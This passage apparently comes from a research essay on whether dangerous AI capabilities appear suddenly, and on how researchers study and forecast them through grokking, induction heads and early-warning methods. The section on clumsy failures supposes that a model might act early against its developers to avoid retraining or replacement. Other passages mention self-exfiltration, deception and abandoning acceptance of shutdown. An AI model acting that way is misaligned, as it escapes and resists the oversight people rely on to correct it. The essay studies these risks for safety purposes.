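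The defenders' other main example was chess. They said that programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of his games against a computer, but ten years later he would have lost 90% of them.

Elo ratings come with a formula that makes this easy to check. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

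E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A program with an expected score of 10% is about 382 Elo points behind its opponent, and one with an expected score of 90% is about 382 points ahead. To go from 10% to 90%, a program therefore has to gain about 763 points, which takes 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years it would have reached only 66%.

The dates look wrong too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that the best program's rating passed the best human's in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902. At a gain of 50 points a year, the best program would have been rated about 2,600 in 2000. A person would have needed about 2,980 to expect a 90% score against it, and the highest human rating on record is 2,882. For a grandmaster rated 2,500, the reversal would have lasted from about 1990 to about 2006, assuming that human and computer ratings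 are comparable.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds one real jump, in 2008, when the best program's rating rose by roughly 200 points, or about four years of normal progress. A period that included 2008 could have seen a faster reversal, but the jump in playing strength would partly explain it, and the example is meant to show that no such jump is necessary.

With the correct arithmetic, the chess example is much weaker evidence for suddenness. Programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, and raising a program's expected score against a fixed opponent from 10% to 90% takes almost a third of that time. At 50 rating points a year, the expected score never rises by more than about seven percentage points a year. The curve is S-shaped, as the defenders say, but the rise from 10% to 90% requires 763 points, so the years it takes are 763 divided by the yearly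 gain. Whether the rise would be sudden for a dangerous task depends on how fast AI improves at that task, which the chess analogy can't show.

Recording only who wins each match also gives much less warning than recording every game. Over a match of 25 games with no draws, even a small advantage per game usually decides the result. A program improving by 50 points a year would go from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning such a match in about three and a half years.

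### Several dangerous abilities at once

The defenders' argument is stronger when an AI would need several abilities to cause a catastrophe. They list the abilities to copy itself out of its developer's control, design viruses, persuade people, and do AI research. All four seem to depend on general intelligence and to become dangerous at roughly the level of the best humans, so they might mature at about the same time. If a system had an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each, it would succeed at all four about 6% of the time. At 90% each, it would succeed at all four about 66% of the time.

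The abilities might instead mature at different times, which would let researchers study some of them in isolation. People who expect sudden thresholds reply that this may not help much. If three of the four abilities are already excellent, the combination becomes dangerous as quickly as the fourth improves. Watching the slowest ability would then give the best warning, provided people know which one it is and no easier route avoids it. AI research is a special case, because a system that is good at it could improve the other abilities.

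This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's missing component, but it doesn't require a threshold in intelligence itself. Each ability can grow smoothly and show up in its own tests. The danger comes from combining the abilities, and evaluators may not have tested the combination.

AI Impacts gives an economic reason to doubt that payoffs jump. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would therefore be very expensive, and buyers wouldn't suddenly be much better off. This argument makes sense for benefits that people can foresee, but it is less reassuring about harm, since the victims of an attack gain nothing from the attacker's high costs. AI Impacts also notes that humans vary widely in skill, so there is no single level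 at which a machine begins to compete with them. This point applies to danger too, since a system that can break into badly defended networks will probably appear before one that can break into the best-defended ones.

### Why clumsy failures might come first

Early arguments about AI risk often assumed that a dangerous system would behave well until it could win against humans, so there would be no partial disasters to learn from before it was too late. Some people now think the way companies develop AI makes this less likely.

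Developers often retrain and replace their models. A model with goals of its own might expect the next round of training to change them, which would give it a reason to act early, even with poor odds. Bensinger's general might launch his coup with too few soldiers if he knew the ruler would replace him on Monday. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system could be excellent at programming but badly misjudge how people will react, and therefore overestimate its chances. And if progress stalls for a while, flawed systems will stay in use longer, with more opportunities to fail in public.

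These are reasons to expect some failures first, but they don't guarantee any. A model that expected its successors to share its goals would have good reason to wait for them. A small failure may also be ambiguous, and the developer may fix the immediate problem and carry on. The argument assumes that systems will be ambitious enough to try something harmful before they are competent enough to succeed, but they could become competent first.

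### What researchers should expect to see

If general ability has a threshold, researchers should see a system improve in many unrelated fields at about the same time, without a matching increase in its training data. That would be strong evidence against Pope's view, since he sees no reason to expect it. If systems cross the threshold by gaining a missing component, the jump should follow one identifiable change, such as better memory, and adding the same component to older models should improve them too. Soares would also expect the system to lose habits from safety training, such as accepting shutdown, soon afterwards.

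If the suddenness comes only from steady progress against fixed obstacles, scores on tests of the separate skills should keep improving at their usual pace. The success rate on the dangerous task should rise through 10%, 30% and 50%, and easier targets should fall before harder ones. This rise should take less time when the underlying skills improve faster. A dangerous combination of skills should become possible soon after the slowest one to develop is good enough, and tests of that skill should give advance warning.

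If fragmented development makes early failures likely, we should also see systems attempt serious harm when they are plainly too weak to succeed. Years without any such attempt would weaken that expectation, but would provide very little evidence about the sharp left turn, because Soares expects systems to look well behaved until they change.

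## Evidence on abrupt learning inside models

Steady learning can have sudden consequences, but the case for a threshold in ability itself would be stronger if models sometimes learned abruptly however their performance was scored. To find out, researchers have tracked models through training and, where they could, analyzed the internal mechanisms behind a new ability. They have found many abrupt changes that still appear under a finer score. In some cases, something inside the model had been changing gradually for a long time, although researchers usually learned what to measure only by studying the finished model.

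The clearest cases involve tiny networks and artificial tasks, and most date from 2022 and 2023.

### Grokking

Small networks sometimes learn their training examples perfectly, fail on new examples for a long time, and then start getting those right fairly quickly. Researchers call this grokking. The test score alone shows no progress for most of the run.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network does between learning its training examples and succeeding on new ones. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training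 data), then rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network turned out to add by rotating, much as a clock does. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because full turns of the hand don't count. The network converts each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency. It then combines the angles of the two numbers and gives each possible answer c roughly the score

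score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the frequencies it uses. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. With a single frequency the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is uncomfortably close, so the network combines five frequencies that all agree only on the right answer.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could go back through training and measure two quantities. The first was the network's loss when it could use only those frequencies. The second was its loss on the training pairs when it could not use them, which indicates how much it still relied on memorised answers.

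| Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Loss using only the five frequencies | Loss on training pairs without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1,400 (memorisation) | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 (circuit formation) | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 (clean-up) | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs the network was building its adding circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out a computation, while its loss on new pairs barely changed. It improved suddenly when it shed the memorised answers. Weight decay, a common training technique that constantly shrinks a network's weights, caused this change because the circuit could add with smaller weights than memorisation needed. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which analyses two-layer networks trained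 on the same kind of task, also describes three stages, with weight decay pruning the unneeded frequencies.

This is a weaker example of advance warning than it looks, because both new measures rely on frequencies that the researchers read off the finished network, and other networks settle on different ones. Measures that don't need this knowledge gave less notice. One of them, which measures how far a network concentrates on a few frequencies, rose sharply only during the clean-up, along with the test score. The total size of the weights started to fall at the beginning of circuit formation, but that doesn't show which ability will appear. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

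In grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising to test data depends on a shortage of data. When networks received fresh examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. On some tasks the fall was still abrupt, so memorisation explains the delay in grokking better than it explains the speed of the change.

### A task with no partial credit

In grokking, the network can reach a low training loss by memorising the training data. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a problem where even training loss barely changes for most of the run. The network sees a string of, say, 50 random bits and has to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. It isn't told which three positions matter, and there are 19,600 possibilities. A guess based on two of the right positions and one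 wrong one scores no better than a coin toss under any scoring rule.

Networks of many designs solved such problems, usually after a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. Three results suggest that training does not find the right positions by random search. Random search should let a few lucky runs succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time a network took depended mostly on its starting weights, and the particular examples it saw made little difference. Widening the network, which should be like running more searches at once, helped much less than it would if the search were random.

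Barak and colleagues found that training instead amplifies a tiny early advantage. From the start, training pushes the weights for the relevant positions slightly differently from the other weights, and these pushes add up. The largest change in any single weight since the start of training grew gradually during the plateau, and it looked different in a network trained on noise. Researchers can use this measure without knowing the solution, unlike the measures for grokking, but it shows only that the network is learning something.

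A few of the networks had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start. So the same task can produce abrupt or gradual learning, depending on the network's design.

### Induction heads

The formation of induction heads is an example of abrupt learning in real language models. A transformer processes text in layers, each containing several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head copies information from some of the earlier tokens, and its attention pattern determines how much it takes from each.

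*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a circuit made of two attention heads. Suppose a story mentions "the Dursleys", and the name is split into the tokens "Durs" and "leys". A previous-token head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next, so the position of "leys" records that "Durs" came before it. When "Durs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses that record to find "leys" and makes the model more likely to produce it next. The circuit works on any repeated sequence, including random tokens that never appeared together in training.

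"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compared how well models predicted the 500th token of a text and the 50th. A model that uses earlier text well should do better on the 500th. Until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower, meaning that models typically gave the correct token less than 1.2 times the probability they gave it at the 50th. By 5 billion tokens the difference was about 0.4, or 1.5 times the probability, and it stayed there for the rest of training. It was similar in models of different sizes. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for large models covered perhaps 1–2% of training.

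All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because the measure is a difference in loss. The change was large enough to leave a small bump in the overall loss curve. The change also made some predictions worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models became less likely to predict "Mrs Potter".

Induction heads need at least two layers to form, and one-layer models never showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models acquired the ability and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In small models, removing the induction heads removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared at about the same time, which the researchers judged from only about 15 points in training.

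Whether the change is abrupt also depends on the reward for copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports an experiment in which training did not reward models for predicting tokens that an induction head could have supplied. The usual abrupt change did not appear. The models still developed a weaker tendency to look for matching earlier text, and some heads may have this tendency slightly before training begins.

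### Why a circuit can form late and fast

A previous-token head and an induction head are of little use without each other, so it is puzzling that training produces both. Training adjusts each weight in whatever direction reduces the loss, and before either head exists, a small step towards one should bring almost no benefit. Nanda and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that an untrained network contains weak, accidental versions of many circuits, and that training strengthens the useful ones. As one part of a circuit improves, the other becomes more useful, so both improve faster.

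A simple calculation shows how this could produce a jump. Suppose the two heads have strengths a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the benefit of the circuit is a × b. Training strengthens each head in proportion to the benefit gained by strengthening it, so a grows at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a. If both start at 0.01, the benefit reaches 10% of its final value only after three-quarters of the time the circuit takes to reach full strength. If the circuit has three parts, each starting at 0.01, and the benefit is a × b × c, reaching 10% takes about 99% of the time.

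Measuring the parts directly would help a lot in the two-part circuit, where each strength doubles at regular intervals. It would help less in the three-part circuit, because halfway through, each strength has risen only from 0.01 to 0.02, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

Barak and colleagues proved a similar result for an idealised network learning the hidden-positions problem. When at least three positions matter, the network spends nearly all of training at an error of 49% or more, then quickly learns the solution. Its weights change continuously throughout, so the improvement is steep but not discontinuous.

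### The same model, trained hundreds of times

These experiments mostly follow a single run to find out why it changes abruptly. Comparing many runs of the same model can also show whether the outcome was inevitable. Zhao and colleagues used 200 seeds at each size for a task of adding long numbers and 250 for a counting task. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, and their runs fell into two groups.

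Exact-match scoring might have created the two groups, so the researchers also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. This score changes continuously as a model improves, but the runs still fell into two groups.

They found the same split in two larger language models from the Qwen2.5 family, after replacing the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and training the models further. They trained on mixtures of news articles and exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, using 80 sets of random weights for each mixture.

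When exam questions made up 5% of the training text, nearly all runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero while others reached at least 25%, the score for random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs did about as well as guessing or better. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model already did so at 10%. The runs also formed separate groups when measured by loss on the exam questions, including some groups that accuracy had hidden. They did not when measured by loss on the training text as a whole, so the split wasn't just due to some runs being worse at everything.

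This is good evidence that the clusters are not caused by how the models were scored, but the ability involved was modest. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model answered in the multiple-choice format at all. The original models could do this before the researchers randomised their last layers, so the runs show how a model recovers an ability, which may differ from how it first acquires one.

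In one grammar experiment, small models trained from scratch learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. A model that has learned the correct English rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Six-layer models were more consistent. Most followed the right rule every time, but a few always followed the wrong one. Either rule gives nearly perfect scores on ordinary test sentences, so a developer who checked only those could not tell which rule a model had learned.

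Among models of the same size, some training runs had the ability and others lacked it, on loss as well as accuracy. This is evidence against attributing emergent abilities to how models are scored, which would lead us to expect similar partial progress across models of one size on a continuous score. The claim that an ability emerges at a particular size is also partly wrong, because the size at which one series of models succeeds depends on luck. The probability of success usually grows gradually with size, even when the most common outcome changes from failure to success between one size and the next.

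Some thresholds remain. No run did well at addition until the network had at least three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, two attention heads per layer. At those sizes, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly, with no gradual rise from the failed runs' scores. Most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes, so the minimum size for learning the task was smaller than an ordinary scaling graph would suggest.

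The probability of success doesn't always rise with size. On the counting task, widening the network lowered average accuracy over part of the range before raising it again. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful ones kept getting better.

This variation could help researchers study a dangerous ability early. If one small model in ten would acquire the ability, a single training run would probably miss it, but 20 runs would have an 88% chance of producing at least one model with it. Researchers could examine that model before larger models acquired the ability routinely. These runs alone would not be enough to forecast when that would happen, and a single small model that lacks the ability is weak evidence that the ability is far away.

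### Attention patterns moved to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues looked for what changes inside a language model when it gains an ability. They tested whether Pythia models could repeat a sequence, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people was receiving something. Larger models acquired all four abilities in more of the runs, and earlier on average.

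For each ability, researchers took the last checkpoint that lacked it and the first that had it. They recorded the later checkpoint's attention patterns on an example, then forced attention heads in the earlier checkpoint to use the same patterns, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They tried this one head at a time and picked the 16 heads that most raised the probability of the right answer. When they forced all 16 at once, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance.

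The researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same example, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Still, changing where the model attended was nearly enough. The earlier model must already have had most of what it needed to use the information once it attended to it. In the repetition task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, and the model needed both.

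This is evidence about causes, but it offers little warning, because the researchers needed the later checkpoint to know which patterns to transplant. In a related experiment on artificial data, they tracked how sharply each head focused. The focus of two heads sharpened in the same short window in which the loss fell.

The artificial tasks suggest which abilities are likely to arrive abruptly. In one task, each output depended on a few neighbouring cells in a row. As the researchers lengthened the row, the plateau grew longer and the fall in loss became more abrupt. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the plateau almost vanished and its length no longer depended on the length of the row. If language models behave in the same way, an ability that depends on finding a few relevant facts in a very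 long record could be especially likely to appear suddenly. That would be relevant to long tasks, but experiments on rows of coloured cells are weak evidence for it.

Most of Pythia's saved checkpoints are also too far apart to show how abrupt the changes were. They are 1,000 steps apart, and a model trains on about two billion tokens in that interval. The whole change that Olsson and colleagues observed took about 2.5 billion. An ability that seems to appear between two checkpoints may therefore have passed through many intermediate stages that nobody saved.

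### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues proposed that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps, and several experiments fit this proposal. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small model to add five-digit numbers, the bumps in its loss curve matched when it learned to produce particular digits. One digit had no visible bump of its own because the model started learning it before it had finished learning another.

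*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a similar pattern in BERT, an older language model. When one of its usual internal structures was suppressed, the model learned to use contexts of different lengths in a series of separate jumps, while its overall loss on test text fell smoothly. The ordinary version seemed to make these jumps at once, but its checkpoints were further apart at that stage of training, so the jumps may have been separate there too.

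Both studies tested for skills that the researchers already had in mind. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require researchers to specify the skills first. It groups training examples whose loss falls at the same time, assuming they depend on the same new skill. It can also split the change in each example's loss according to the direction in which the model's weights were moving. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, the loss on individual examples was enough to distinguish the digit positions, but the researchers found the skill of carrying a digit only after splitting the loss by direction. Examples that require carrying also require other skills, and improvements in those can hide the moment when the model learns to carry.

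A model can learn even a single skill in stages. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model could start repeating different sequences correctly at different points in training, although it used many of the same attention heads for them. Average performance over many sequences would therefore rise more gradually than performance on any one of them.

These findings support part of the 2022 guess that deception, which combines many skills, would develop more smoothly than any single benchmark task. Some researchers who had studied grokking were less confident. They expected abrupt changes to matter a great deal and thought it was far from obvious whether deception would depend on one circuit or many.

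Whether an ability appears suddenly depends largely on how the skills behind it combine. If each skill contributes a little by itself, performance improves smoothly, as overall loss does, but an ability that needs every skill is out of reach until the model learns the last one. If an ability needs ten skills, and the model is equally likely to learn each one at any point in training, it would on average learn the ninth 82% of the way through and the tenth at 91%. A test of the whole ability would show nothing until the tenth, while separate tests would have detected the other nine as the model learned them. If the skills strengthen each other, the model could learn them closer together, which would leave less warning.

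Long-horizon planning probably has some features that make progress gradual and some that make it abrupt. A system with a poor memory can still plan a little, and one that rarely notices its mistakes can finish short tasks, so progress in either skill should show up in ordinary tests. But a long task may need memory, error-checking and a sense of priorities all to be good at once. The experiments on small models can't show which feature matters more, because none of them tracked an ability this broad. Baherwani and colleagues point out that their largest model had well under a billion parameters and their tasks were elementary. The adding circuit took a great deal of manual work to understand, even in a single-layer network.

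Testing the parts of planning separately would be a sensible precaution. Researchers studying addition could check that they had found the important parts by removing them and seeing whether the network failed. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for planning, so the tests might still miss the skill that develops last.

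## Whether the arrival of a capability can be forecast

Testing the parts of planning separately would show which parts a model already has, but not when the others will arrive. Developers need some idea of that timing before and during a large training run.

Forecasting a capability before a training run is a different problem from forecasting it during one. Before a run, the forecaster has smaller models that lack the ability and wants to know how much larger a model must be to have it. During a run, the forecaster follows one model and wants to know at what step of training the ability will appear. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. Someone who correctly predicted that a 13-billion-parameter model would learn to add might not know when in its training that would happen.

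### What counts as a forecast

Many things inside a model change before an ability appears, so it is easy to find something that looks like a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that researchers have proposed many early-warning signs without scoring any of them as forecasts. A sign that appeared at step 1,000 of every training run would come well before any late ability, but it would be useless because it would appear whether or not the ability followed.

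Howe's rules for scoring are stricter. The forecaster first defines the ability's arrival as a fixed score that the model must reach. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to that event, and an alarm that comes afterwards gets no credit. The forecast should include an interval as well as a single date. A 90% interval should contain the arrival in about nine runs out of ten. The forecaster also needs runs in which the ability never arrives, because the false-alarm rate is the share of those runs that set off the alarm. The forecaster then fixes every number in the alarm rule and tests the rule once on new runs.

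False alarms matter most when the ability is rare. Suppose one training run in 20 produces a dangerous ability, and an alarm catches every such run but also goes off in 5% of the others. About half of its alarms will be false. Small tests can't rule out a 5% false-alarm rate. If an alarm stays silent in all ten harmless runs of a test, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

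### Fine-tuning weak models to predict strong ones

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to forecast capabilities across model sizes. It tests whether models that all score at chance on a task can be used to predict when better models will score above chance. The method relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task.

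They measured how good a model is by its loss on ordinary text, and described its score on a task as

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises once it starts. The score stays at B until the loss has fallen to E, and then climbs in a straight line. E is therefore the point of emergence, and the aim is to predict it using only models whose loss is still above it.

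Fine-tuning makes this possible because it moves the point of emergence. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, models begin to solve them at a higher loss, which means that weaker models can do it. The more examples they train on, the further the point moves. Snell and colleagues described the shift with what they call an emergence law,

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. They fine-tuned many weak checkpoints on different amounts of data, and fitted this curve and the one for the score together. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that people put in a prompt. The value of E there is the forecast for a model that nobody has fine-tuned.

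With made-up constants (k = 0.03, α = 1, C = 1.8, natural logarithms), the law implies that models fine-tuned on 3,000 examples would start to improve at a loss of 2.04, and models fine-tuned on 300 at 1.97. For a prompt with five examples, it gives 1.85. This last figure is an extrapolation, because the smallest fine-tuning sets on which weak models still showed the ability often had a few hundred examples.

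Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and compared its forecasts with the performance of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of the point where the capability actually appeared. The researchers then removed the best 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, step by step, to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

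| Benchmark | What it tests | Computation needed for emergence, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | school maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The method forecast something that the weak models' ordinary scores did not show. In a further test on MMLU, it correctly predicted which of two OpenLLaMA series, trained on different data, would reach the point of emergence at a higher loss.

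These forecasts do not extend far ahead, though. If each new model uses ten times the computation of the last, a factor of 4.3 covers a little over 60% of the distance between them on a logarithmic scale, and a factor of 1.9 covers less than 30%. Snell and colleagues contrast this with the thousandfold range that OpenAI reported for tasks on which models had already begun to improve. They also determined their method's range afterwards, by checking which forecasts had succeeded. Some forecasts from weaker checkpoints missed by too much to fit on the graph, and on GSM8K a near miss fell between two successes. A forecaster working in advance would have to rely on the method's own error estimates to judge which forecasts to trust.

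An error of 0.1 nats also corresponds to a large difference in model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast when models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family would start to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They forecast that emergence would come at a loss about 0.15 nats lower, which they converted into a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, a model would have to be more than four times as large to lower the loss by 0.15 nats. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

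Even an accurate forecast of this kind gives only the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing. The score at which the capability becomes dangerous may be much higher, and the method is not designed to predict how quickly the model's score will rise towards that level.

### Where the trends break

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step at which a predictable quantity becomes an unpredictable score. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and tracked performance on each question separately as training computation increased.

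On a benchmark of hard science questions, the log-likelihood of the right answer correlated strongly with computation (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The next step in scoring compares the right answer's probability with the probabilities of the wrong options, and after it only about 40% of the questions still had such a strong correlation. Converting the result into accuracy weakened the correlation further.

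Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore also has to know how the probability of each wrong option will change. For a given probability on the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong options could vary by many orders of magnitude, and averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out this variation.

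This limits how far finer scoring can help. In an earlier paper, from 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that jumps are a mirage and recommended the Brier score because it changes smoothly. But in the 2024 experiments, the Brier score was hardly easier to predict than the probabilities it was calculated from, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options.

Multiple-choice tests may be a special case, since an AI agent asked to break into a network doesn't choose from a list of answers. But irregular trends are common in general. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed a smooth curve of the expected form. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, were too noisy to interpret, or showed no trend.

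The 39% figure describes the shapes of curves, so it doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts would fail. Someone with the right method might predict a jump, as Snell and colleagues did. Some of the irregularity comes from too little data. In one set of models, scores on a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend, but a trend appeared in another set that covered a wider range of losses.

They also found that small changes in an experiment can change the kind of curve it produces, which makes forecasting harder. On CommonsenseQA, one research group's models improved steadily, while another group's alternately improved and got worse. The groups' experiments differed in details such as the number of answer options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. When loss was measured on ordinary web text, one training corpus seemed to produce better results on a question-answering test for a given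 loss, but when loss was measured on computer code, a different corpus did.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this work, reports more encouragingly that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even when researchers change the model's size or architecture. Snell and colleagues' method depends on that correspondence, and their main test kept the data the same. A company that improves its data for each new model would lose some of this regularity when it tries to forecast what the new model can do.

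### Rare behaviour in a model that already exists

An ability can also seem to arrive when the model has not changed. If a model produces a particular dangerous output once in a million requests, a test with 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of catching it. Once people have sent a million requests, there is a 63% chance that at least one has produced it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict rare behaviours from small tests. Each request has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. As the number of requests grows, the logarithm of the highest probability approaches zero along a power law.

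For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-billion (1 in 10⁹) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million (1 in 10⁶) chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 9 to 6, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 should have an exponent of 4, or one chance in 10,000, and the worst in 100,000 should have an exponent of about 2.7, or roughly one chance in 460. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

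The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude models. From 900 test requests, they forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000 requests to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the settings they tried, forecasts of this worst-case risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

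The remaining forecasts could be badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers and judging them. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests.

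This method forecasts how one model will behave as the number of requests grows, so it can't predict what the next model will be able to do. It can still correct a common misreading of tests, because a model may already have an ability that it never displayed in 1,000 attempts, but show it only rarely. The method would be harder to apply to planning over long periods. Jones and colleagues could calculate a tiny probability directly because the output was short, whereas a plan that takes days can succeed in countless ways.

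### Alarms during training

Nanda and colleagues could see a network's addition circuit form long before its test scores improved, but only by using frequencies they had taken from the fully trained network. Two 2026 studies of grokking look for measures that don't require information from the trained network.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of training updates matters. Xu trains one copy of the network on a small batch of examples A and then on another batch B, trains a second copy on B and then A, and compares the resulting weights. The commutator defect is the difference between these weights divided by the sizes of the two updates. It is zero when the order makes no difference, and it grows as the effect of one update comes to depend on the other. Xu treats the defect as a warning of grokking when it reaches ten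 times its early value and also exceeds a fixed minimum.

One of Xu's tasks was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Twelve of the 13 runs grokked. In 11 of them, the alarm came before grokking, with 44% to 97% of the time to grokking still left, but the twelfth grokked without an alarm. On a second task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the alarm came before grokking in at least 14 of the 15 runs that grokked.

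The alarm is much less useful for predicting when a capability will arrive. Two SCAN runs that differed only in their seeds both triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fits a formula in which the lead time on SCAN is 0.149·t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks. Nobody knows t in advance, so a forecaster would have to work it out from the time of the alarm. The formula also can't hold for long runs, because it puts the alarm before the start of training when t is more than about 39,000 steps. One of the runs used to fit it grokked at step 115,000.

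The false-alarm rate is unknown. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means only that those runs didn't grok. Xu doesn't report whether the alarm went off in them. It may have, because in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, well above the tenfold rise that the alarm requires, though the fixed minimum might have kept it from going off.

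*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) tests a measure of how a network represents its inputs just before it gives an answer. The measure compares the distance between groups of inputs that have different answers with the spread inside each group. It should rise as the network starts to sort the inputs properly, even if the final layer can't use the sorting yet. Across eight seeds of a modular multiplication task, the measure rose enough to trigger a warning an average of 950 steps before grokking, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. The total size of the weights, an older indicator, changed only after grokking.

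When the network trained on 40% of the possible examples instead of 30%, Golwala's alarm came 500 steps late, and at 50% it gave no advance warning. This is partly because the method takes its baseline at step 3,000, after the 40% run had already grokked. Golwala also stopped five runs 200 steps after the alarm. Their accuracy ranged from 7% to 99%, so the alarm indicated that a change was under way but not how long it would take. Golwala does not report a false-alarm rate.

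### Thirty runs of the same small model

Howe tried to meet the full set of requirements with induction heads, which let a model copy a repeated sequence. Induction heads rely on a previous-token head, their known precursor, and Howe asked whether its formation could be used to predict when the model would learn to copy.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different seeds. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor crossed a fixed level a median of 975 steps before a model learned to copy, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The models crossed that level in almost the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

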